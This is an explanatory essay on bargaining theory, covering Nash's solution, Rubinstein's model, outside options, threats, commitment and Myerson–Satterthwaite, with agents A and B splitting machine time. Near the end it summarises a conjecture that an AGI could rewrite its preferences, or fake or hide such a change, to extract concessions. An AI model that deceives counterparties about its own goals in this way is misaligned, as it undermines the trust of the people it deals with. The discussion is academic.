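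Suppose B proposes eight hours for itself and truthfully states values of 1/3 for A and 1 for B. A proposes nine hours for itself, which is worth 0.75 to A and 0.375 to B, but claims that B's value is 0.7. A's stated values have the higher total, so its proposal goes to the vote. B can accept an outcome worth 0.375 or take a 70% chance of its favourite outcome. B takes the gamble, which leaves A with at most a 70% chance of four hours. A would have done better by agreeing to B's proposal from the start. The arbitrator doesn't need to know anyone's utilities, but A and B must know each other's.

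### Doing without comparisons

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules avoid comparing the agents' utilities, which seems prudent when nobody can say what the right unit is. But they also discard information that sometimes matters. In Peitler's example, an object is worth $100 to one agent and $50 to another, and a scale-independent rule must treat them as if both valued it at $50. Ng makes the broader point that questions of equality and distribution require comparisons of utility. An arbitrator who refuses to compare utilities can't give A more hours on the grounds that A needs them more.

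One could be even more cautious and use only the order of each agent's preferences, not their strength. According to Kıbrıs, Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that when two agents have infinitely many options, this leaves only the rules that always let the same agent take everything and the rule that always recommends disagreement.

To see why, suppose each agent can use all 12 hours and its utility is its share of the machine, so the two utilities add up to 1 on the frontier. A rule that recommends six hours each picks the point (1/2, 1/2). Now replace A's utility with the square of its share, and B's with 1 minus the square of A's share. Neither agent's order of preference has changed, and the utilities on the frontier still add up to 1. Since the graph is the same, the rule must pick (1/2, 1/2) again. But that point now gives A about 8.5 hours, so the rule would recommend two different divisions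 for the same preferences.

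## How do offers and counteroffers settle the division?

Nash's rule and its rivals leave out who makes the first offer, how long a reply takes and what happens after a refusal. Those details can determine who gets the hours when A and B haggle without an arbitrator, and models that specify each move can show how.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

In the ultimatum game, A proposes a division and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, the talks end and both get nothing. Suppose B announces that it will refuse anything less than eight hours. If A believes this, its best move is to offer eight. Neither gains by changing only its own strategy, so this is an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to every other division on the frontier.

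But if A offers one hour anyway, B gains 3 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so it does better to accept. Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes threats like B's because it requires each agent's strategy to be a best reply even at points the agents never expect to reach. B then accepts any offer above zero, so A keeps nearly all 12 hours.

Now suppose B can refuse A's offer and make one counteroffer. The machine still has 12 hours available, but both jobs finish later, so a deal in the second round is worth only 90% of the same deal in the first. This fraction, the discount factor, is 0.9 for both agents. We can solve the game backwards. In the second round, B can take the eight hours it needs, for a utility of 24. In the first round, that is worth 0.9 × 24 = 21.6 to B, the same as getting 7.2 hours immediately. A therefore offers 7.2 hours and keeps 4.8, and B accepts.

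If A could make one more offer after that, the same method would give A 10.92 hours. Making the last offer remains an advantage even when it is many rounds away. With 20 rounds A gets about 6.09 hours, and with 21 it gets about 7.01. This is a problem if nothing in the situation fixes which round is last.

### Rubinstein's model

Rubinstein (1982) removed the deadline in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. A proposes a division, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, B makes a proposal one round later, and they keep alternating until someone accepts. Earlier offers don't bind either side. If they never agree, both get 0.

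This game also has many equilibria that rest on empty threats. Ray (2006) shows in *Binding Agreements I* that any division can be an equilibrium outcome if both sides always propose it and refuse anything less, since neither can gain by deviating alone. But the threat to refuse is not credible. An agent that expects nine hours next round should accept 8.5 now, because nine hours after a delay are worth only 8.1.

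In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each proposer offers just enough to make the other side indifferent between accepting and waiting. Let a be the hours A gets when A proposes, and b the hours A gets when B proposes. Then

12 − a = δ_B (12 − b) and b = δ_A a,

where δ_A and δ_B are the discount factors. The first equation makes B indifferent and the second does the same for A. (We can work in hours because each agent's utility is proportional to its hours in the relevant range.) Substituting the second into the first gives A's share of the machine when it proposes first:

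a / 12 = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B).

With both factors at 0.9, A gets about 6.32 hours and B gets 5.68. If B refused, it would get 6.32 hours a round later, worth 5.68 to it now. If A's factor rises to 0.95 while B's stays at 0.9, A gets about 8.28 hours. A more patient agent loses less by refusing, so the other side has to offer it more.

Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that no other subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. Suppose there were several, with both factors at 0.9. Let m be the fewest hours A gets in any of them when it proposes, and M the most B gets in any of them when B proposes. If B refuses A's offer, it can hope for at most M hours next round, which are worth 0.9M now. B will accept anything better than that, so A can always keep at least 12 − 0.9M. When B proposes, A can refuse and be sure of at least 0.9m, so B never gets more than 12 − 0.9m. Combining the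 two,

m ≥ 12 − 0.9(12 − 0.9m) = 1.2 + 0.81m,

so m is at least 6.32. Exchanging "fewest" and "most" throughout shows that A's highest possible share is also 6.32 hours, which leaves only one outcome.

A and B agree on the first offer. If B refused, A would get 5.68 hours one round later, worth about 5.12 now, so A has no reason to demand more than B will accept. The prospect of delay determines the terms even though no delay occurs. According to Kennan's argument about strikes, fully informed bargainers should behave this way.

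### How short rounds lead back to Nash

The first proposer has an advantage. If B had gone first, with both factors at 0.9, A would have got 5.68 hours instead of 6.32. The advantage shrinks as replies get faster, because the responder then loses less by refusing. If each round took a tenth as long, A would get 6.03 hours by going first and 5.97 by going second. As the time between rounds approaches zero, both shares approach six hours, which is Nash's division.

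When A proposes, the utilities are about (6.32, 17.05), and when B proposes, they are about (5.68, 18.95). Moving from A's proposal to B's multiplies A's utility by 0.9 and divides B's by 0.9, so both proposals give the same product of utilities, about 107.7. As the rounds shorten, the two proposals move closer together along the frontier, and their products remain equal. They can only meet where the product is largest, which is 108 at six hours each. The same argument works for frontiers of other shapes.

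When one agent is more patient, the limit maximises a weighted product instead. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that each side's weight is inversely proportional to the rate at which it discounts the future. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, A loses value about half as fast as B, so its weight is about 0.67 and it gets 8.07 hours, whoever makes the first offer. This answers the complaint that an economist can choose the weights after seeing the deal, since one could in principle measure patience beforehand.

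However, these utilities come from choices between earlier and later deals, whereas Nash's come from choices between gambles. One could also represent A's extra patience by changing the shape of its utility function and keeping its discount factor equal to B's. The same division would then maximise an unweighted product.

### Which disagreement point?

Nash's formula requires each agent's utility from disagreement, but talks can fail in more than one way. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two models of alternating offers. In one, the agents want to settle because they are impatient. In the other, they don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a risk that an outside event ends the talks for good. Both models have a single subgame-perfect equilibrium that approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very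 small, but they differ in what counts as disagreement.

Suppose that if the talks collapse, A will get time on another machine, worth 3 to it, and B will get nothing. If the agents settle because they fear a collapse, the disagreement point is (3, 0). The product (x − 3) × (36 − 3x) is largest at x = 7.5, so A gets 7.5 hours. If the talks cannot collapse and the agents settle because a delayed agreement is worth less to them, the disagreement point is (0, 0), which is what they would get by arguing forever. If they are equally patient, A then gets six hours. The other machine doesn't help A in this case because A can never end up with it.

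The utilities should also match the pressure in each model, reflecting attitudes to time in the first and attitudes to risk in the second. When both pressures are present but the risk of collapse dominates, the weights become nearly equal, so A gains very little from its patience.

The distinction matters in wage negotiations. Economists often put the disagreement point at what each side could get by leaving for good. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues argue that for bargaining during a strike it should be what each side receives while the strike lasts, such as strike pay. (An option to leave by choice works differently again, as a limit on what an agent will accept.)

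### What the Nash program can justify

Nash thought that axioms and games should support each other. In the resulting Nash program, game theorists look for games whose equilibria reproduce an axiomatic solution, to learn what sort of negotiation the solution suits.

In 1953, Nash began with the game of secret simultaneous demands, which has many equilibria. He then made the agents slightly unsure how much there is to divide, so that asking for a little more adds a little risk of getting nothing. Suppose A demands about nine hours and B about three. Asking for ten more minutes adds the same risk for either agent, but B gains much more in proportion to its share. If the risk is just high enough to stop A from asking for more, B will still want to. Both are content with their demands only when each asks for about six hours. As the uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium with some chance of agreement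 approaches Nash's solution.

Other games support other solutions. In one designed by Hervé Moulin, A and B bid probabilities for the right to propose first. Suppose A wins with a bid of 60%. If B rejects A's proposal, B may make a counteroffer, but a referee carries it out with only 60% probability, and otherwise neither gets anything. B could therefore demand its favourite outcome and expect 0.6 × 24 = 14.4, so A has to offer B that much. This leaves A with 7.2 hours and produces the Kalai–Smorodinsky division. Binmore and colleagues question whether an "auctioning of fractions of a dictatorship" counts as bargaining.

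*Sixty-seven years of the Nash program* (2020) defends the program as a link between cooperative and noncooperative game theory and argues that it is still worth pursuing. If a game's equilibrium produces a particular solution, that solution is a sensible forecast for real negotiations that resemble the game. This does not show that the division is fair. It also does not settle which solution A and B should use, because A would do better under Moulin's procedure than by exchanging rapid offers with an equally patient B.

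### How much depends on the assumptions

The prediction of a single, immediate agreement can fail even when the agents know everything about each other. Suppose each agent loses a fixed amount, instead of a percentage, with each round of delay. If A loses the value of half an hour per round and B loses the value of a full hour, Rubinstein shows that A gets the whole machine by proposing first. If they lose equal amounts, there are many equilibria. In some of them, when the losses are small enough, the agents refuse several offers before settling. Binmore and colleagues note that these delays need not vanish as the rounds get shorter.

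The strike model in which a union decides each period whether to stop work is another exception. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) shows more generally that alternating offers can have many subgame-perfect equilibria when the agents' payoffs during a disagreement depend on what they do to each other.

The number of equilibria also depends on how finely the time can be divided. If A and B can trade only whole hours and both have a discount factor of 0.95, any whole-hour division on the frontier can be an equilibrium. Suppose they expect A to get nine hours and B three. If A offers B only two, B does better to refuse, because three hours next round are worth 2.85 now. B's threat to refuse is credible because waiting loses it only 0.15 hours, while the smallest possible concession loses it a full hour. Two programs that exchange offers every millisecond lose almost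 nothing by waiting a round, so the theorem would give them a single answer only if they could divide the machine's time very finely.

The model also assumes fixed turns. In *A Rubinstein bargaining experiment in continuous time*, Leng (2023) lets either side propose at any moment, but a side that has made an offer must wait a set time before it can make another or accept the other side's. In equilibrium they still agree at once, and a longer wait gives an agent a larger share.

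A and B must also understand the game in the same way. In Rubinstein's equilibrium, B's expectations do not depend on what A has done so far. If A has demanded nine hours 20 times in a row, B must still expect A to accept 5.68 hours next time. In practice, B might decide that A is stubborn or sees the situation differently, and the proof would no longer apply. Binmore and colleagues suspect that doubts about an opponent's rationality cause at least as much delay as doubts about its preferences. The result can also fail when there is private information or a third bargainer.

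### What people do in the laboratory

When people play the ultimatum game, proposers usually offer far more than the minimum, and responders reject a substantial number of offers that would have left them better off, both contrary to what the theory predicts.

Experiments with alternating offers have produced similar results. Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, found that subgame-perfect equilibrium predicted little of what bargainers did when it assumed they cared only about money. First proposers had an advantage whether or not the theory predicted one. Some bargainers rejected an offer and then proposed a division that would pay them less. Ochs and Roth concluded that bargainers cared about more than money. Their result counts against the theory's usual application more than against its logic, because refusing an insulting offer is not a mistake for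 someone who would rather lose a dollar than accept it.

Most such experiments imitate delay by shrinking the sum of money after each refusal. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) made people wait for their money instead. Their 348 participants bargained in pairs over $50. In the main treatment, each refusal postponed one person's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and both knew this. Each refusal also carried a 25% chance of ending the game with no deal. The people with the shorter delays, who lost less from a refusal, got more, as Rubinstein's model predicts. But their advantage averaged less than 3.5% of the money, and about half of all opening offers were equal splits. Close to 75% of pairs agreed at once, whereas the theory predicts that all of them would.

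The advantage was no longer statistically significant when every payment, including those from immediate agreements, came a week later. In another treatment, each refusal delayed both sides' payments by a week, but one side had to wait an extra week for any payment, and that side did better. Kim and colleagues attribute this to present bias, an extra impatience for immediate rewards. Someone who cannot be paid today therefore has less to lose by refusing today's offer.

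*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* examines offers and counteroffers on more than 25 million eBay listings. A third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement. Most of the others ended late or without a deal. Theorists usually attribute such delays and failures to what buyers and sellers do not know about each other.

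## What gives one side the larger share?

In Rubinstein's model, the side that loses less by waiting gets more of the machine. An agent can also gain bargaining power from having an alternative to the deal, a way to hurt the other side, less fear of a breakdown, or a way to make its refusals believable.

### What A has without a deal

Suppose A can get computing worth 4 to it elsewhere, and B can't. How much this helps A depends on how A would get it.

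If A receives the 4 only when some outside event ends the talks, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (4, 0). Nash's product becomes (x − 4) × (36 − 3x), which is largest when x is 8. A gets the equivalent of the four hours it would have had if the talks had ended, plus half of the other eight.

A might instead earn the 4 gradually during the talks. Suppose it makes 0.4 per round on a slow machine that it will give up once it has a deal. With a discount factor of 0.9, this income would be worth 4 in total if the talks never ended. If A refuses B's offer, it gets 0.4 now and can make its own proposal a round later, so B must offer 0.4 + 0.9a hours rather than the earlier 0.9a. Solving the two equations again gives A about 8.21 hours if it proposes first and 7.79 if B does, and both approach eight as the rounds get shorter. These two cases match the two pressures to settle that Binmore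 and colleagues modelled in 1986, the risk of breakdown and impatience.

The third possibility is an outside option, which A receives only by choosing to leave. A can get about six hours by staying. If the option is worth four hours, B knows A would not leave for it, so A still gets about six. If the option is worth eight, A would leave if B offered only six, so B has to offer eight. B has no reason to offer more, because A can punish an offer of eight only by leaving, which would also get it eight.

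| A's alternative | Hours A gets if it is worth 4 | Hours A gets if it is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if an outside event ends the talks | 8 | 10 |
| Income while the talks continue | 8 | 10 |
| Option to leave by choice | 6 | 8 |

The status quo is the arrangement in force when the talks begin, and it may differ from all three. Suppose A has nine hours and B has three under an old agreement. If that agreement lapses when talks open, it gives A no bargaining power in these models, though A may resent getting less. If it stays in force until both sides replace it, A can keep its nine hours by refusing every change. Similarly, a union keeps the old wage during a holdout but not during a strike.

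If A could get 8 hours elsewhere and B could get something worth 5, no division of 12 hours would satisfy both, and they would be right to part. It also matters when an agent can leave. In the calculation above, A can leave only after hearing an offer from B, so B always has a last chance to keep it. Avner Shaked studied bargaining by telephone, where A can hang up as soon as B refuses its offer. A can then present that offer as final. B believes this in some equilibria but not in others, so the theory no longer gives a single answer. Software that can drop a connection at any time is closer to the telephone case.

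Economists had often used outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula, which gives A ten hours when A's option is worth 8. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared this method with the strategic prediction that an option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would take it. The strategic prediction performed well by comparison.

Other experiments fit the theory less well. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied outside options, discount factors, the chance of termination and the first mover in every combination. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and outcomes were often inefficient. People without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a larger difference between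 two conditions, behaviour tended to differ more. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had people earn their disagreement payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one person's disagreement payoff was more than half of the amount to be divided, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Subjects still responded less to their bargaining position than the theory predicts.

An outside option can even harm its holder when the other side has private information. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* describes a model in which buyers who value the goods little can show this by delaying their replies. If the seller can break off and sell on the open market, delay becomes a less useful signal. Buyers who value the goods highly then no longer always accept the seller's offer at once, and the seller ends up worse off.

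### Choosing a threat

So far A's fallback has been fixed. In his 1953 paper, Nash extended his theory to cases where the sides can threaten each other. Each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and they then bargain from the disagreement point that the two threats create.

Suppose A can erase some of B's stored work, which would cost A 1 and B 7. This threat moves the disagreement point to (−1, −7), and the product becomes (x + 1) × (43 − 3x). A now gets six hours and 40 minutes without erasing anything. But carrying out the threat would leave A worse off than walking away, so B has reason to give in only if A has committed in advance to carrying it out. Nash assumed that both sides could make such commitments, and showed that the choice of threats has an equilibrium and that every such equilibrium leads to the same agreement. A threat that improves A's final deal must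 worsen B's, so the sides choose their threats as they would in a game of pure conflict.

The calculation is easier when the sides can pay each other. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give the example of two hot-dog vendors in a town with 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Their daily profits in dollars, with vendor 1's first, are:

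| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both sell there and make $400 in total. Together they would make $680 if vendor 1 had the beach to itself.

Kalai and Kalai split any such game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs. In the competitive part, player 1 receives half the difference between the payoffs and player 2 loses the same amount. The "coco value" (short for cooperative–competitive) adds the best result of the first part to the value of the second:

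v₁ = max (u₁ + u₂)/2 + minmax (u₁ − u₂)/2,

v₂ = max (u₁ + u₂)/2 − minmax (u₁ − u₂)/2.

The minmax term is half the difference between the players' payoffs when player 1 tries to make that difference as large as possible and player 2 tries to make it as small as possible. For the vendors, the highest average profit is (600 + 80)/2 = 340. Half the difference is 40 or 20 if vendor 1 goes to the airport, and 260 or 100 if it goes to the beach, depending on where vendor 2 goes. Both therefore choose the beach, which gives a minmax term of 100. The coco value is (340 + 100, 340 − 100) = (440, 240). To reach it, vendor 1 takes the beach, earns $600 and pays vendor 2 $160. Without payments, they would toss a coin for the beach under Nash's rule, and their average profits would be $420 and $140.

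*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that all the major theories with chosen threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, give the same solution when two fully informed players can pay each other. Because money provides a common unit, each theory splits the improvement over carrying out the threats equally. The result also requires binding agreements and players who care only about their average payoff, not about risk.

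A less attractive feature of the coco value is that a player's value never falls when that player acquires a new option. Kalai and Kalai defend this by arguing that an arbitrator should encourage players to reveal their options, because revealing them increases the total. But this defence doesn't cover options that are useful only for causing harm. If A and B count their gains in dollars, A's ability to erase B's work raises A's share of the $28 from $14 to $17, although it creates nothing. Agents that settled their disputes this way would have a reason to look for ways to damage one another.

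### Fear of a breakdown

An agent that dislikes risk gets a smaller share under Nash's solution. Suppose A's utility is the square root of its hours, so that it would accept three guaranteed hours instead of a coin toss between 12 hours and none. Nash's product is then √x × (36 − 3x), which is largest at x = 4. A's share falls from six hours to four, although it still wants as many hours as it can get.

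At six hours each, giving A 1% more time now raises A's utility by only about 0.5% but still lowers B's by 1%, so the percentage changes no longer balance. They balance when A gets four hours and B gets eight, where both changes are about 0.5%.

In 1981, Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved the general result that an agent gains when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. It holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule too, which reduces A's share from 7.2 hours to about 6.2. The theorem assumes that the outcome of any agreement is certain. Roth and Uriel Rothblum later showed that a cautious agent can do better than a bold one when a deal might turn out worse than no deal, because the other side has to compensate the cautious agent for that risk.

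### Binding oneself first

The economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom to concede. B's threat to refuse fewer than eight hours was empty in the ultimatum game. But if B can make itself unable to accept less, and A learns of this before making its own commitment, A does best to take four hours. For example, a government might send a negotiator whose instructions only an absent legislature could change. Schelling also stressed that such commitments are hard to make genuine.

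In 1982, Vincent Crawford modelled what happens when both sides try to commit themselves to a demand. Each makes its demand without knowing how much it would lose by backing down, then learns its own loss and decides whether to stand firm. Crawford found that the talks can end in impasse, and that increasing the loss from backing down does not necessarily make impasse less likely.

In a simplified version, A and B can each try to commit to demanding eight hours. Each attempt has a one-in-four chance of succeeding, and an agent whose attempt fails can back down freely. If only one attempt succeeds, that agent gets eight hours and the other gets four. If neither succeeds, they get six each, and if both succeed, they get nothing.

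If B doesn't try, A gets 6.5 hours on average by trying and six by not trying. If B does try, A gets 5.625 by trying and 5.5 by not trying. A therefore does better by trying in either case, and the same is true of B. When both try, one negotiation in 16 ends in impasse, and each agent averages less than the six hours they could have agreed on.

Now suppose each attempt to commit succeeds half the time. A no longer wants to try if it is sure that B will. In the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each tries two thirds of the time, and impasse becomes more common, occurring in one negotiation in nine. In other equilibria, only one agent tries, so there is no impasse. But each agent would prefer to be the one that tries, which could start a race to commit first.

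### When one bargainer is a program

Patience can win a bargainer a larger share. When a program bargains for a person or firm, its patience often depends on how much delay would hurt that person or firm. B itself doesn't get tired, but if its owner needs results by Friday, B is an impatient bargainer.

Replying faster can help a side even when both are equally impatient, because less value is lost before its counteroffer. Suppose A's software prepares counteroffers ten times as fast as B's human adviser. If B keeps 90% of the value of a deal after each refusal, A keeps about 99%, and A gets about 11 of the 12 hours. This result is derived from Rubinstein's model and is not a forecast for real markets. Shorter delays brought only a small advantage in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but that experiment included a risk of breakdown, which should weaken the effect.

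In Leng's model, slowness helps a side at another point in the talks, after it makes its own offer. A person who sends an offer and turns off the phone for the weekend might gain a similar advantage over a program that can reply within a millisecond, because the program can't use its speed if nobody is there to read its counteroffer.

Copying lets an AI seller talk to many buyers at once. Suppose the seller has one item that is worth $10 to one buyer, $6 to another and nothing to the seller. If the seller can talk to only one buyer at a time, and can switch only when it is its turn to make an offer, the second buyer doesn't raise the price, because the seller could make the same offer without switching. The price is then about $5. If the seller can name a price to both buyers at once, it gets about $6, because the second buyer would pay almost that much.

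This gain depends on what the traders expect. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* studies a game with one seller and two such buyers. The price approaches $6 if strategies depend only on the current situation. If they can also depend on what happened earlier in the talks, patient traders could settle on any price from $5 to $10. Copying can also work against the seller. A buyer with an assistant program can collect quotes from many sellers, and buyers of an AI agent's labour may be able to hire an identical copy elsewhere.

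A firm that runs 10,000 negotiations can risk one breakdown more easily than a person selling their only house. The theorem about risk therefore predicts a larger share for the firm, provided its programs bargain to maximise the average result. A program instructed to close a deal at almost any price would behave more like a very cautious person.

Fixed instructions can serve as a commitment. If B's program has no authority to accept fewer than eight hours, and A can verify this, A may have to accept four. The commitment is much weaker if B's owner can change the instructions during the talks. A program's instructions can also help a person bargaining against it. If the program accepts any offer that beats disagreement, a person who can make a believable final offer will get nearly everything. People may have an advantage in making refusals believable, since they often reject small offers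 in ultimatum experiments. A person with a copy of the program could also rehearse against it to find the smallest offer it will accept.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, consider a more extreme form of commitment, in which an artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI with broad abilities) rewrites its own preferences. In their example, two agents must divide $100 or get nothing. If one would suffer enormously from receiving less than $80, the other will probably concede $80. In the machine example, A would demand 9.6 hours, and B would still gain 7.2 by agreeing. Under Nash's rule, A could not get a larger share merely by caring more about every hour, because the rule ignores the unit of A's utility. A would have to change its preferences so that a small share is worse for it than no deal.

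If both agents change their preferences this way, they both get nothing. The change is worthwhile only if an agent expects to do better by its old preferences, cares how others will treat it, and can let them observe at least part of its new preferences. Miller and colleagues add that others would look for evidence that is hard to fake, because an agent would do even better by pretending to change, or by hiding a mechanism that later restored its old preferences. They offer all this as conjecture, and say we should be very uncertain how such an agent would modify itself to gain an advantage in negotiations. A person who can't read the program's code has no particular reason to believe it has changed, or to concede anything. If it really has changed, it will then refuse a $50 share that it would once have accepted.

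## Why does private information block good deals?

In Rubinstein's model, bargainers agree at once because each can work out exactly what the other will accept. Real bargainers usually have to guess, so a seller may ask for more than the buyer is willing to pay and lose the deal, even though a lower price would have suited them both.

### Guessing the buyer's limit

Suppose A owns an hour on the machine it doesn't need, and B might buy it. Only B knows its own value for the hour, which is the most it would pay. A knows that this value is between $0 and $1, with every amount equally likely. A names one price, and B accepts or rejects it.

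At a price of p dollars, B buys with probability 1 − p, so A's average revenue is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, where A makes 25 cents on average. The hour is worth nothing to A and something to B, so they should always trade, but at this price B declines half the time. The missed trades are the less valuable ones, so A and B together gain 37.5 cents on average instead of 50, a loss of one quarter.

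A has good reason not to lower its price. At 40 cents it would sell more often, but its average revenue would fall to 24 cents. The problem would disappear if B named the price instead, since B knows that A will accept a cent. It is much harder to solve when each side knows something that the other doesn't.

### A theorem about every possible procedure

Suppose A may also have a use for the hour. Its value to A is private too, and equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $1. A and B should trade whenever the hour is worth more to B, which is half the time. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) asked whether any procedure, such as haggling, sealed bids or a mediator, could get them to trade whenever they should.

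Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, if the following conditions hold. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere in their ranges, which overlap. The agents care only about their average gain in money. Participation is voluntary, so an agent that knows its own value must not expect to lose by taking part. Both agents play equilibrium strategies, and no outsider adds money.

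The revelation principle lets us study all possible bargaining procedures without checking each one. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask each agent privately for its value, work out what an agent with that value would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If an agent could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if it had a different value, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. A mediator to whom both agents do best to tell the truth can therefore reproduce any equilibrium outcome, and we only need to show that no such mediator can arrange every worthwhile trade.

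### The price of honest answers

Suppose B values the hour at 60 cents but tells the mediator 50. It would then get the hour as often, and on the same terms, as a buyer who really values it at 50, and would gain 10 cents more each time. To make honesty worthwhile, the mediator must leave the 60-cent buyer better off than the 50-cent buyer by at least 10 cents times the 50-cent buyer's chance of trading.

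We can repeat this comparison in tiny steps, starting from a buyer whose value is zero. If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, which is the chance that A's value is lower. Its expected gain must therefore be at least

∫₀ᵛ t dt = v²/2.

Averaged over B's possible values, this is 1/6 of a dollar. A needs the same amount, because it could gain by overstating its value. Together they need 1/3 of a dollar, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, because they trade half the time and their values then differ by an average of 1/3 of a dollar. The mediator is therefore short by the remaining 1/6, or about 17 cents per negotiation.

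The mediator can use this subsidy to charge B the value A reports for the hour and pay A the value B reports. Neither agent's report affects its own price, so neither has a reason to lie. If the hour is worth 40 cents to A and 60 to B, then B pays 40 and A receives 60. Each agent gains 20 cents, but the trade creates only 20 in total, so the mediator pays the other 20.

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no cheaper subsidy would work. In general, the smallest one is

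∫ F_A(t) (1 − F_B(t)) dt,

where F_A(t) is the probability that A's value is below t, F_B(t) is the same for B, and the integral runs from B's lowest possible value to A's highest. It is positive whenever the ranges overlap. If A's value were always below 40 cents and B's always above 60, a fixed price of 50 cents would suit them every time.

The condition that participation be voluntary also matters. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found efficient procedures that need no subsidy, but some participants expect to lose from them. A never trades if its value is $1, and B never trades if its value is 0. If the procedure treated both sides alike, each would expect to lose about 8 cents in these cases and would rather not take part. A and B could avoid this problem by signing a binding agreement before either learns its value, when both expect to gain.

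### What A and B can still achieve

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, under any rules, B's value must exceed A's by at least 50 cents on average in the trades that take place. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average difference would be only 33 cents, so A and B have to give up some of the trades with small gains. Under the best feasible procedure, they trade only when B's value exceeds A's by at least 25 cents. They then trade with probability 9/32 instead of 1/2, and their average gain, counting the cases where they don't trade, is 9/64 of a dollar instead of 1/6. They lose 44% of the worthwhile trades but less than 16% of the gains.

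A simple game achieves this. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), studied a rule under which the buyer and seller submit sealed offers. In the split-the-difference version, A and B trade at the average of the two if B's bid is at least as high as A's ask. In one equilibrium,

A asks (2/3) × (A's value) + 1/4,

B bids (2/3) × (B's value) + 1/12.

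If the hour is worth 40 cents to A and 80 to B, A asks 51.7 cents, B bids 61.7, and they trade at 56.7. If it is worth only 60 cents to B, B bids 48.3 cents and they don't trade, although a price of 50 would have left each of them 10 cents better off.

To see why B doesn't simply bid more, note that A's asks are spread evenly from 25 cents upwards. If B raises its bid b by a cent, it wins some extra deals, each worth v − b. But it also pays half a cent more in every deal it would have made anyway. The two effects balance when

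v − b = (b − 1/4) / 2,

which gives B's bidding rule.

The theorem covers every procedure, so A and B cannot do better than this by exchanging more messages. They can easily do worse, for example if A always asks for $1 and B always bids $0. They then never trade, and neither can gain by changing only its own offer.

| Procedure | When they trade | Chance of trade | Average total gain | Share of possible gain |
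|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator with a subsidy | B's value is higher | 50% | 16.7 cents | 100% |
| Split the difference | B's value is higher by at least 25 cents | 28% | 14.1 cents | 84% |
| Price fixed at 50 cents | A's value is below 50 cents and B's is above | 25% | 12.5 cents | 75% |
| A names a final price | B's value is at least halfway from A's value to $1 | 25% | 12.5 cents | 75% |
| Broker who maximises its own profit | B's value is higher by at least 50 cents | 12.5% | 8.3 cents, including the broker's profit | 50% |

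The fixed price does surprisingly well for such a crude rule. In *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, Kang and Vondrák (2019) point out that it gives neither side a reason to lie, whereas the split-the-difference equilibrium requires each side to have correct beliefs about the other. They also prove that if both values come from the same distribution, a price equal to the distribution's mean always secures at least half of the possible gains.

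### Waiting as evidence

After the failed negotiation above, each agent could work out the other's value from its offer, so both would know they had walked away from a gain of 20 cents. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) recounts Peter Cramton's criticism that one-round procedures assume traders can commit to walking away from a gain they know exists. But if A and B expected a second round, they would bid differently in the first.

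Cramton (1984), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, modelled talks with no fixed end, in which neither side can commit itself and neither knows whether a trade is worthwhile. The two sides have to convey some of their private information before they can agree. B cannot show that the hour is worth little to it just by saying so, because every buyer would like A to believe that, but it may be able to show it by waiting.

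Suppose the deal is worth either 80 cents or 30 cents to B, and A doesn't know which. A wants 50 cents, but will accept 20 if convinced that B's value is 30. An 80-cent buyer gains 30 cents by paying 50 now, and would gain 60 by waiting and paying 20. It will stop pretending to be a 30-cent buyer only if waiting reduces the value of the deal by at least half. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, that takes seven rounds. A 30-cent buyer would lose money by paying 50, so it waits, and by then its 10-cent gain is worth just under 5 cents. Waiting is evidence of a low value because a buyer with more to gain from the deal also loses more by delaying it.

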